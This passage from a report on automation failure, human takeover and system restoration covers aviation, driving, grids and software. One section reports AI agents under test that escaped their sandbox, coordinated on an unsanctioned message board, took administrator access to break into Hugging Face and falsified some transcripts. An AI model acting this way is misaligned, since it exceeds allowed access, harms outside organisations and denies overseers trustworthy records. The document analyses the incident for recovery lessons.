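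BEA attributed the accident to more than skill loss, and its findings on training are mostly about things the copilots had never practised. Neither had been trained to fly by hand or to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had encountered stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for their A320 qualifications, which they received in 1998 and 2004. Those exercises took place at low altitude, and the trainees knew the stall warning was coming.

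Some of this may still be decay, since the copilots had gone years without a stall exercise and could have forgotten what they once knew. Certification relies on pilots remembering how to recognise a stall from training early in their careers, although they hardly ever meet one. The BEA does not separate decay from missing training when it criticises practices that limit pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills.

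The displays also made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings were inconsistent but did not display a message about it. The messages that did appear listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and replaced each other quickly on the screen. No instrument confirmed the stall warning or showed the angle of the wing to the air. A separate altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, which probably added to the difficulty.

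Crew coordination also failed. The captain had not clearly said who was in command while he rested, and he implicitly left the less experienced copilot in charge. The other copilot soon took the lead, though no one said so. He saw the climb and asked for a descent, but didn't give a pitch angle or target altitude. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do. The regulations did not require teamwork training for a crew of two copilots.

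BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in the cruise. Four of the crews did not identify the problem, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their heights varied by only about 1,000 feet. These crews were not much better at diagnosis than the crew of flight 447, but they kept the aircraft steady until the readings came back. BEA could only study cases with enough data, so the 13 may not be typical, but they suggest that operators can survive a poor diagnosis if they can keep the system in a safe state meanwhile.

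### Why diagnosis takes practice

Operators diagnose problems fastest when they recognise a pattern. An experienced operator sees familiar signs and recalls what to do, without reasoning from first principles. According to BEA, the response depends on how often the person has met the problem in training or real operations. It is automatic after enough exposure, but with less the operator has to identify the problem and apply a rule. If that fails, the operator must build a new understanding of the situation, which is slow and takes up attention that may be needed for flying.

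Both copilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator in the previous six months. In that exercise the speeds disagreed but no warning messages appeared, whereas over the Atlantic there were many, so what the copilots saw did not match what they had learned to recognise. Recent practice therefore doesn't guarantee a diagnosis if training always presents the failure in the same form.

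When no pattern fits, the operator has to reason about causes. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, and the copilots had also covered the subject in class. The investigators took the unchecked climb as a sign that the copilots had not properly absorbed this material. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people retain little theory unless they use it.

Operators also need the habit of checking one source against another that does not share its faults. The copilot who noticed the climb had checked more than his own display and said "according to all three you're climbing". All the airspeed displays depended on Pitot probes, but the pitch and thrust readings did not. By the time the captain returned, the nose was about 15 degrees up and the engines were near full power, yet the aircraft was falling fast, a combination that does not occur in normal flight.

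Cross-checking can also go wrong. The same copilot switched his colleague's display to another source of airspeed data, presumably to give him a good reading. But the original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading. To cross-check well, an operator needs to know that a second source exists and which source is likely to be right. Such knowledge may be easier to lose than skill with the controls. In a simulator study of 16 airline pilots, hand-flying skills held up better than the thinking that goes with them.

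### Is "loss of situation awareness" an explanation?

BEA mentions an internal Air France safety review that listed "situational awareness" among the main causes of many incidents. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object that this kind of explanation only renames the error and treats the new name as a cause. The investigator says the crew failed to recover because they lost situation awareness, then cites the failure to recover as evidence that they lost it.

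They argue that terms of this kind replace one broad label with another, whereas a scientific explanation would break the event down into measurable parts. Claims based on such terms are also weak as theories if no observation could contradict them. Hindsight makes the label especially tempting, because an investigator who knows which facts turned out to matter can always find one that the crew missed.

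Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, by comparing what people believe with what is true. A person with poor awareness may perform well while the automation works, and the deficit shows only when the automation fails. The concept of situation awareness also has practical uses, because an overloaded worker needs different help from one who has misunderstood the situation.

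The reply to the charge of circularity holds for the laboratory experiments. In the navigation experiment, the researchers scored comprehension from people's answers and recovery from the time they took to decide, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. The 1999 experiment is stronger evidence against circularity because awareness improved under automation that barely helped performance. That could not have happened if "awareness" were just another word for good performance.

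Dekker and Hollnagel are right about most accident reports, though. Nobody questioned the crew of flight 447 during the descent, and saying that they "lost situation awareness" adds nothing to the fact that they never identified the stall. An investigator can do better by naming the specific mistaken belief and finding out where it came from. We can only hypothesize that the pilot flying took the shaking for a sign of overspeed, but anyone can check whether his training materials explained shaking this way, and an airline can correct them if they did.

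## Intervening: taking over, stepping down or stopping

An operator who has diagnosed the failure, or has run out of time to do so, has three main options: taking full manual control, stepping down to a simpler automatic mode, or stopping the system. On the Royal Majesty, an officer who doubted the GPS position could have steered by hand, set the autopilot to hold a compass heading, or stopped the ship while someone worked out where it was.

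Manual control takes the most skill, because the person has to keep making every correction the machine was making. Stepping down to a simpler mode takes less dexterity but more knowledge of the system. The officer would have had to know that holding a compass heading removes the dependence on GPS but doesn't correct for wind and current, so the ship would still have drifted. A simpler mode doesn't help if it relies on the same broken sensor, and it may lack protections the operator is used to, like the stall protection missing on flight 447.

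Stopping an automated system often takes only the press of a button, but it can require the most authority. A needless stop burdens passengers, customers or an employer, and an operator who expects to be blamed for it may hesitate. Some people are only allowed to stop the system. For example, a robotaxi passenger may see a danger clearly but not be allowed to steer.

Designers can build the operator's authority into a system. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipes. The operator approves each step before the arm starts the next, and can switch to guiding the arm with a stylus. The operator connects the stylus when it points the same way as the tool, so the arm should not jump at takeover. Step-by-step approval suits bolting because the work can pause until the operator responds, but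 a car on a bend cannot wait for approval.

### How large a correction, and when

Bainbridge's claim that unused manual skills lose their sense of amount and timing can be put into numbers. Suppose a car's automatic steering fails and leaves the car 40 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre. Once a second, the driver makes a correction:

new deviation = current deviation − k × deviation the driver is reacting to

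Here k is the strength of the correction. A practised driver reacts to the car's current position and removes half the deviation each second (k = 0.5). An unpractised driver may correct too strongly (k = 1.5), or too late, by reacting to where the car was a second ago. The table gives the deviation in centimetres, with negative numbers for positions left of centre. The car was in the centre before the failure, so a driver who reacts late does nothing in the first second.

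| Seconds | Practised | Too strong | Too late | Too strong and too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | −20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −80 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −10 | −50 |
| 5 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −10 | 70 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −5 | 145 |

Either fault alone causes weaving that dies out, but both together cause weaving that grows. After two seconds, the driver in the last column has crossed to the left of the centre but is still reacting to the car's earlier position on the right, and so steers further left. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so this driver leaves the lane in the sixth second.

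In this model, if a driver reacts without delay, the swings shrink as long as each correction is less than twice the deviation. With a one-second delay, each correction must be less than the deviation itself. In a real car the limits are lower, because turning the wheel changes the car's direction first and its position later.

An operator who knows they are out of practice can therefore compensate by making small corrections and waiting to see their effect. This is sound advice for a process that changes slowly, but it is less useful to a driver who will reach the edge of the road in four seconds.

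### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have studied the return to manual work in several fields, including air traffic control, but have timed it most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to first brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or the event that made a takeover necessary.

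Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long drivers chose to wait more than how fast they could act. Drivers generally took over faster when the situation was urgent. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average.

People were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Some of this gain may come from expecting another request rather than from practice. In a few experiments, drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster than those who could not.

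An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are. A 2025 preprint by Liang, Calvert and van Lint lists an experiment in which young drivers, talking on the phone in heavy traffic, had an average takeover time of 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a log-normal curve, which is common for such data, about 1 driver in 60 would still not have responded after 7 seconds, the warning time that researchers commonly use. The studies in the preprint recommend warning times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

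Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) conclude in the published version of their review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, that outcomes improve as the warning time exceeds what a driver needs, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may, for instance, mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a warning time that adapts to the driver and the situation, though researchers don't yet know how to set it reliably.

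### From touching the controls to driving steadily

Liang and colleagues also separate physical readiness, such as putting a hand back on the wheel, from the first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, possibly because it is closer to a reflex. Putting a hand back on the wheel quickly is therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood the road ahead.

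Even a deliberate input only starts the recovery. Li, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) note in *Stabilization Time after Mode Switch in Conditionally Automated Driving* that researchers have paid little attention to how long drivers take to settle afterwards. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) measured this in two simulator experiments for *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Drivers' steering and speed became steady after eight to ten seconds, but their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle.

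At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 75 metres in 2.72 seconds and between 220 and 280 metres in eight to ten. If the two sets of results apply to the same driver, the car travels another 150 to 200 metres between the driver's first action and steady driving. A warning designed to give only 2.72 seconds would therefore leave the driver to deal with the hazard while still driving unsteadily.

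In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements, arm muscles and steering of 15 drivers during those seconds, as they had to avoid an obstacle on a test rig. The drivers hardly steered in the first second, overshot between about two and six seconds, and then became steadier. Most of the overshooting happened while they were still taking in the scene, because they began to steer before they had finished looking around.

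The researchers judged that drivers had recovered physical control when the balance between opposing arm muscles stopped fluctuating by more than 10%. Skilled drivers reached that point after 5.8 to 7.2 seconds, and novices after 9.3 to 10.8 seconds. The groups were very small, and muscle activity is an indirect measure of control.

A larger simulator study supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, Dai, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers. After taking over, the experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply. Denser traffic shortened takeover times, contrary to earlier findings, so drivers who take over quickly in one setting may not do so in another.

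These comparisons show that manual skill matters after a takeover, and it seems to affect the quality of control more than the speed of the first reaction. They don't show that skilled drivers become like novices when they stop driving by hand. Unlike novices, these drivers may keep much of their skill or regain it quickly.

### When the right action fails

Practice can shorten a takeover only if the system gives the driver enough time to respond. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover when they were about to leave the lane, one with an average of 0.56 seconds' warning and the other with 0.47. Even the fastest average in the 2019 meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow, and it covers only the time until the driver starts to respond.

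The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people, show how a correct action can also become physically impossible. An automated system called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The runaway-trim checklist told pilots to flip two cut-out switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. In this report's terms, they had to step down and then take over that part of the work.

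Using the switches could work. Indonesian investigators found that on the evening before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and flew on to their destination.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the switches, about two minutes after take-off in March 2019. According to Ethiopian investigators, the first officer then tried the wheel and reported that it did not work. The stabiliser was already set well towards nose-down and the aircraft was flying very fast, which greatly increased the force needed to turn the wheel. The crew apparently reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off.

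Better training could have helped with some of this. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and reducing it would have limited the speed. The pilots could also have used the electric trim switches on their control columns to bring the nose up further before they disconnected the motor. But they had to find the right order of actions amid false readings and a stall warning, and each delay made the wheel harder to turn. Practice might have helped them act sooner, but it couldn't have given them the strength to turn the wheel once they were late.

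The designers had also expected too quick a response. A United States House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Few airline pilots will ever be better prepared than a test pilot, so if a test pilot responds too slowly, the remedy is to change the aircraft.

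### Is it always safe to stop?

Bainbridge thought that if a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. Many machines meet that condition. But stopping a machine may leave the physical process running, which someone or something still has to control.

Bainbridge's example of a system that people must stabilise because they cannot shut it down is an aircraft in flight. If the pilots disconnect a faulty autopilot, they have to fly the aircraft themselves, and steady flight is safe only until the fuel runs low. For failures that are fast but not instantaneous, Bainbridge suggested that operators might "buy time" with manual responses practised until they need little thought. This requires frequent practice in a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the system to be sure that the responses cover every category of failure.

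A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but this alone doesn't make it safe, because the used fuel goes on producing heat as its radioactive atoms decay. This decay heat is roughly 6% of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour, and about 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled the power supplies for their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

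Stopping can be hazardous even for a car, which seems better suited to it because it has no altitude to lose and little stored heat. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described driverless taxis that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

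The cars belonged to Waymo, whose software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software sometimes also requests confirmation that its choice is safe. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion in some places.

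A backlog can build quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 20 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 30 a minute. They can keep up with 25 requests a minute, but at 40 the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A new request then takes ten minutes to reach the front of the queue, even though every worker is still as skilled and fast as before.

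Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stopped cars. It also doesn't mention communications failures, although Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks and warned that robotaxis could lose contact with remote staff. The backlog that Waymo blames for the delays may therefore not fully explain them.

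Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It said this kept them from adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles. Unlike a parked car, a car stopped in an intersection is not in a safe state, so the software or the remote worker has to choose where to stop as well as when. Reaching a safe place may require the car to keep driving for a while with the fault or uncertainty that gave it a reason to stop.

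The company's remedy was to give the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the load on remote staff in the next power cut, but it helps less in an emergency that the engineers have not foreseen, when many cars may again need help at once.

Even getting the cars moving again could take some planning. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the halted robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

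## Restoring the system to a sound state

Once Waymo had parked its cars, staff could at least see where each one was. Other failures leave damage that is harder to find. A program may alter thousands of records before anyone stops it, and the wrong records look just like the right ones. Someone has to work out what changed, which parts of the system to trust, and in what order to restart them.

An automated system's errors can keep causing harm after people switch it off. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how organisations copy an AI system's outputs into their records as if they were accurate, then base later decisions on them. The paper is mostly conceptual, and nobody has documented a lasting effect from one of its two examples, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. The other example is better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible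 fraud in childcare benefits, and a parliamentary inquiry found that about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, government reports showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

### Three routes back

An operator can return to a saved earlier state, correct forward from the present state, or rebuild by hand.

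Returning to a saved state usually means restoring a backup. This requires a complete, readable copy from before the failure began, so the operator has to know when it began, which may be long before anyone noticed. The organisation must also be able to lose or re-enter all data recorded since the copy was made. If the backup contains the faulty program as well as the data, restoring it brings the fault back.

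Correcting forward means repairing the bad changes while keeping the good ones. The operator must be able to tell them apart, usually from a log of what changed each record. The operator must also know or calculate the right values, because a wrong correction adds a second error.

People rebuild by hand when they have no good copy and cannot trust the system's current state enough to repair it. They work from sources the failure could not have affected, such as paper forms, a bank's records or the original program files. They also need to know what a sound system looks like, which is a problem for an organisation that has lost its manual know-how.

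None of these routes reverses effects outside the system. Some of those effects can be reversed in other ways, such as by refunding money, but others cannot, such as a dose of medicine already given to a patient. In more than 1,600 cases, Dutch youth-protection services removed children from their homes as an indirect result of the benefits scandal, and correcting a database does not undo those removals. People can sometimes limit the consequences of an irreversible event. For example, changing a stolen password makes the old one useless, even though the thief still knows it.

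### Six hours of wrong records

Suppose a gas supplier uses an automated process to turn meter readings into consumption records. Its newer meters count in cubic metres and its older ones in hundreds of cubic feet, so the process has to multiply the older meters' readings by 2.83 to convert them. After a software update at 08:00, it multiplies every reading by 2.83. Staff stop the process at 14:00.

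By then the process has written 6,000 consumption records. A fifth came from old meters and are correct. Meanwhile, other programs have recorded payments and address changes and sent out 500 bills, 400 of them based on wrong consumption records. The supplier has a backup from 08:00, just before the update.

| Records added since 08:00 | Number | Effect of restoring the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong consumption records | 4,800 | Removes them |
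| Correct consumption records | 1,200 | Loses them |
| Payments | 900 | Loses them |
| Changes of address | 300 | Loses them |
| Wrong bills | 400 | Removes the supplier's copies, but customers still have the bills |
| Correct bills | 100 | Loses the supplier's copies |

Restoring the backup would remove 5,200 wrong records and 2,500 good ones. The supplier would also no longer know which customers had received a wrong bill. Correcting forward avoids this, but it takes more steps:

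1. Staff stop billing and payment collection as well, because both use the consumption records. They copy the database as it stands, in case the repair goes wrong.
2. They find out when the fault began. If the first complaint concerns a reading from 11:00 and they repair only the records from then on, 2,400 wrong ones remain. They have to search back until the readings from new meters are correct again.
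3. They separate the wrong records from the good ones. Dividing all 6,000 consumption records by 2.83 would repair 4,800 and spoil 1,200, so they need a reliable list of which customers have old meters.
4. They recalculate the wrong records on the copy, and compare a sample with something the process did not write, such as photographs of the meters.
5. They apply the repair, withdraw the 400 wrong bills and send new ones. If a customer owed £50 and has already paid £141.50, the supplier refunds £91.50. It keeps the record of the payment, because the money really did move.
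6. They restart the corrected conversion process first and check its output, then billing, and payment collection last. If they had restarted billing before the repair, it would have produced more wrong bills.

The supplier could instead restore the backup and re-enter what came in after 08:00. That works for payments, since the bank has its own list. But if customers changed their addresses by telephone and the only record was in the database, staff would have to take the new addresses from the copy made in step 1 or ring 300 customers.

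Anyone with the right password can restore a backup, but to correct forward, staff have to know how a reading becomes a bill and which programs use it along the way. An employee who used to calculate bills by hand might recognise a factor of 2.83 at once, while someone who has only ever watched the software might notice only that some bills are high.

### Restarting an electricity grid

After a total blackout, operators have to rebuild the power grid piece by piece. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with a "black start" at stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric ones. Each of these stations supplies a small island of lines and customers, and operators gradually enlarge the islands and join them together.

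At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, which was all the demand in both countries. Hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco helped restore supply, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from ACER, the European Union's energy regulator.

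Power Peak Digest summarises the restoration using the official investigators' factual report. Some of the first black starts failed, and certain lines repeatedly disconnected. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, eight islands were running in Spain, and operators could reconnect part of the country to the rest of Europe. They had fully restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's by 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

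A rough calculation shows why operators can't simply switch everyone back on. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. Suppose an island has 200 megawatts of turbines, whose spinning parts store energy equal to 3 seconds of full output. If operators connect a town that uses 40 megawatts, the frequency at first falls by

50 × 40 / (2 × 3 × 200) ≈ 1.7 hertz per second

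At that rate the frequency reaches 47.5 hertz, where power stations typically disconnect to protect themselves, in one and a half seconds. The turbines may not respond in time, and the operators would then have to restart the island. In a continental grid a thousand times larger, connecting the same town would barely change the frequency. Operators of a small island therefore have to add customers in small blocks and let the frequency settle after each one.

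ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the investigation's final report in March 2026. The 49-member panel included grid operators and regulators, and its chairs came from two operators unaffected by the blackout. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*, the panel credited comprehensive restoration procedures for the recovery times. It also recommended strengthening the "robustness and preparedness of restoration processes", according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

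Plans made in advance plausibly saved hours, because operators in dozens of places had to act in a compatible order and had no time to negotiate one. But it's impossible to tell from a single blackout how much rehearsal contributed compared with a good written plan, plentiful hydroelectric power or neighbours with spare electricity. The failed first attempts also show that a plan needs alternatives at each stage.

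### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

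OpenAI had already attempted one restoration before the break-in. According to its August 2026 technical report, a monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' unexpected activity, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 4 July a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages went down, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found, and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents again reached the internet.

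The rebuilt service worked but was not sound. The agents found another weakness in it, and the people leading the incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another or why this mattered. They had done the equivalent of restoring the gas supplier's database and switching the faulty process back on.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into part of its production systems. | Nobody has connected its agents with the attack. |
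| 16 | It announces that it has found an intrusion by AI agents and closed the way in. It does not know whose model was responsible. | |
| 17 | | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | | An alert at 12:03 UTC points to unusual activity in its own systems. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 | It confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI has found in its agents' files. | It concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
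| 21 | | It discloses its role publicly. |

Correct attribution came nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. It required the two companies to compare their findings, because the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure and at first showed no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing who the attacker was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They also had to check whether the intruder had altered anything that customers download, since tampered software would have spread the damage to other organisations. They found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that the published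 software was clean. On 16 July they were still working out whether the intruder had seen customers' data. Later findings, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), narrowed the customer content accessed to five datasets.

Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Its staff had first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to a freely available model on the company's own machines, and now advise others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. A rehearsal with realistic attack data would probably have revealed the problem earlier.

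In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Agents in a separate test had regained administrator access on the 19th with material left behind by earlier agents. Because deleting accounts was not enough, OpenAI began a full rebuild of the compromised computing cluster, its database and its storage. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but on the 29th they found one more version still running.

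Investigators also had to check the records they relied on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every falsification it saw was small. An organisation that restores a system from logs needs at least one log that the failed automation could not write to.

METR did not examine OpenAI's repairs, so the account of what the company rebuilt comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. Neither company's account suggests that its responders had forgotten how to rebuild a server. OpenAI had more obvious difficulty judging how far the problem extended and when it was safe to resume. Its new response plan is meant to settle who may approve restoration.

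### Why people rarely practise restoration

Pilots can practise hand-flying on an ordinary flight, but fully rehearsing a restoration means taking the system out of service. A one-hour practice blackout in Spain, at the level of demand on 28 April, would deprive customers of more than 25,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. It might also last much longer, because a black start can fail.

Real events don't supply the missing practice either. Suppose a grid collapses completely once every 20 years on average, and an operator spends ten years in its control room. If collapses occur at random, the chance that the operator never restores the grid for real is e^(−10/20), or about 61%. Most operators who do restore it will do so only once.

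Grid operators rehearse restoring power after a blackout in parts, as European rules require. They start individual power stations without outside supply and practise the wider sequence in simulators. Starting a station this way tests its equipment and gives its crew some practice, but it can't show how several islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, will behave when operators in different places enlarge and join them under pressure.

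Software companies can practise more cheaply by restoring a backup onto a spare machine, but they don't always do so. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's main database. Staff then discovered that the regular backups had been failing unnoticed, which a single trial restoration would have revealed. They recovered most of the data only because the same engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier, and they lost much of what users had added since.

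Hospitals cannot stop treating patients to practise working on paper, so staff usually rehearse briefly or in one department. Larsen and colleagues' *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018) examined 76 patient-safety reports from periods when electronic records were unavailable. In nearly half, staff had no fallback procedure or had not followed it. People file such reports when something has gone wrong or nearly has, so the figure overstates how often procedures fail, but it shows that having a paper fallback doesn't mean staff will use it well.

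A drill that ends when the computers come back also gives staff no practice at restoring the records. Nurses and doctors still have to enter the paper notes into the electronic record, match each one to the right patient, and make sure nobody gives a second dose of a drug because the first is recorded only on paper.

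## How unused skills decay over time

Operators rarely rehearse a full restoration, and many go months or years without taking manual control. Psychologists call the loss of skill over such a gap "skill decay", and they call the time between the last practice and the next test or use the "retention interval". In a typical study, people train on a task, take a test, and take it again after weeks or months away from the task. An operator, by contrast, keeps watching a machine do the task during the gap.

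Overlearning means practising beyond the point where a person first meets the required standard. A trainee who first gets a drill right on the tenth attempt and carries on to the twentieth has overlearned it. Relearning savings measure how much less practice the skill needs the second time:

savings = 1 − (practice needed to relearn ÷ practice needed to learn)

If a drill took 20 attempts to learn and 5 to relearn, the savings are 75%. A person can have high savings and still fail the first attempt after a gap in practice.

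Some early researchers studied skill decay by testing themselves. In the 1900s, a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that people in such experiments usually performed worse after the break than before it, but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

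### Steering, following steps and judging

An operator's skills may fade at different rates. A continuous motor skill, such as flying by hand, consists of constant small adjustments. A procedure, such as starting a power station without outside supply, is a fixed series of separate actions. Diagnosis depends on judgement.

In *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught novices to fly a simulator by instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The novices could still control the aircraft fairly well, but they had forgotten a substantial part of the procedures. Four months was a long gap for the time, and Tatel lists it among the longest in a 1987 review of the field, apart from those in the early typing and juggling studies.

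Repetition may be one reason for the difference. A person who steers for ten minutes makes hundreds of corrections and sees the effect of each. A checklist step may come up only once in a session, and skipping it may have no visible effect.

Researchers know least about diagnostic judgement. Tatel left it out of his analysis, which covers only skills that involve movement. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reports larger losses on mental tasks than on physical ones, but the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with diagnosing a reactor fault.

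*Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) describes a small study of 27 surgical residents. Regular tests during their research years reduced errors in the rule-based steps of an operation, but not in its overall strategy. Practising the steps may therefore do little to preserve judgement.

### Two curves that agree for a month

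Suppose an operator loses 10% of a skill in the first month without practice. Two formulas that psychologists often use for forgetting both fit that fact:

constant proportional loss: share kept = 0.9^months

power curve: share kept = (1 + months)^−0.15

Under the first formula, the operator loses a tenth of their remaining skill every month and keeps 28% after a year. Under the second, the proportional loss gets smaller each month, and the operator keeps 68% after a year.

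The choice of curve changes how often the operator needs to practise. If the job requires at least 70% of the original skill, and each practice session restores all of it, the operator needs a session every 3.4 months under the first curve and every 9.8 months under the second. If the job requires 90%, the operator needs to practise monthly under either curve. So the shape of the curve matters most for tasks that can tolerate some loss of skill.

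It is hard to tell from published results which curve is right. Main and Anderson cite a 2014 review by the General Medical Council, the British regulator of doctors, which found that clinical skills decline over 6 to 18 months, steeply at first and then more gradually, a pattern that fits both curves. Even when the operator loses the same proportion of remaining skill each month, the loss shrinks from ten percentage points in the first month to three in the twelfth.

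Group averages can also make forgetting seem to slow down when each person is losing skill at a constant rate. Suppose half the trainees lose 2% of their remaining skill every month and the other half lose 18%. The group loses 10% on average in the first month. At that rate it would keep 28% after a year, but it actually keeps 44%, because the slow forgetters hold most of the remaining skill. A researcher who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that each person's forgetting had slowed down.

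### What the meta-analyses found

Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. They measured skill loss in standard deviations, which reflect how much people differ. After a loss of one standard deviation, an average trainee performs at a level that about 84% of trainees exceeded at the end of training.

Tatel later repeated Arthur and colleagues' analysis on studies published up to 1998, but included only skills that involve movement. The table shows the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. The figures for Arthur and colleagues come from Tatel's table of their findings, and Tatel's own figures are for measures of accuracy.

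| Retention interval | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
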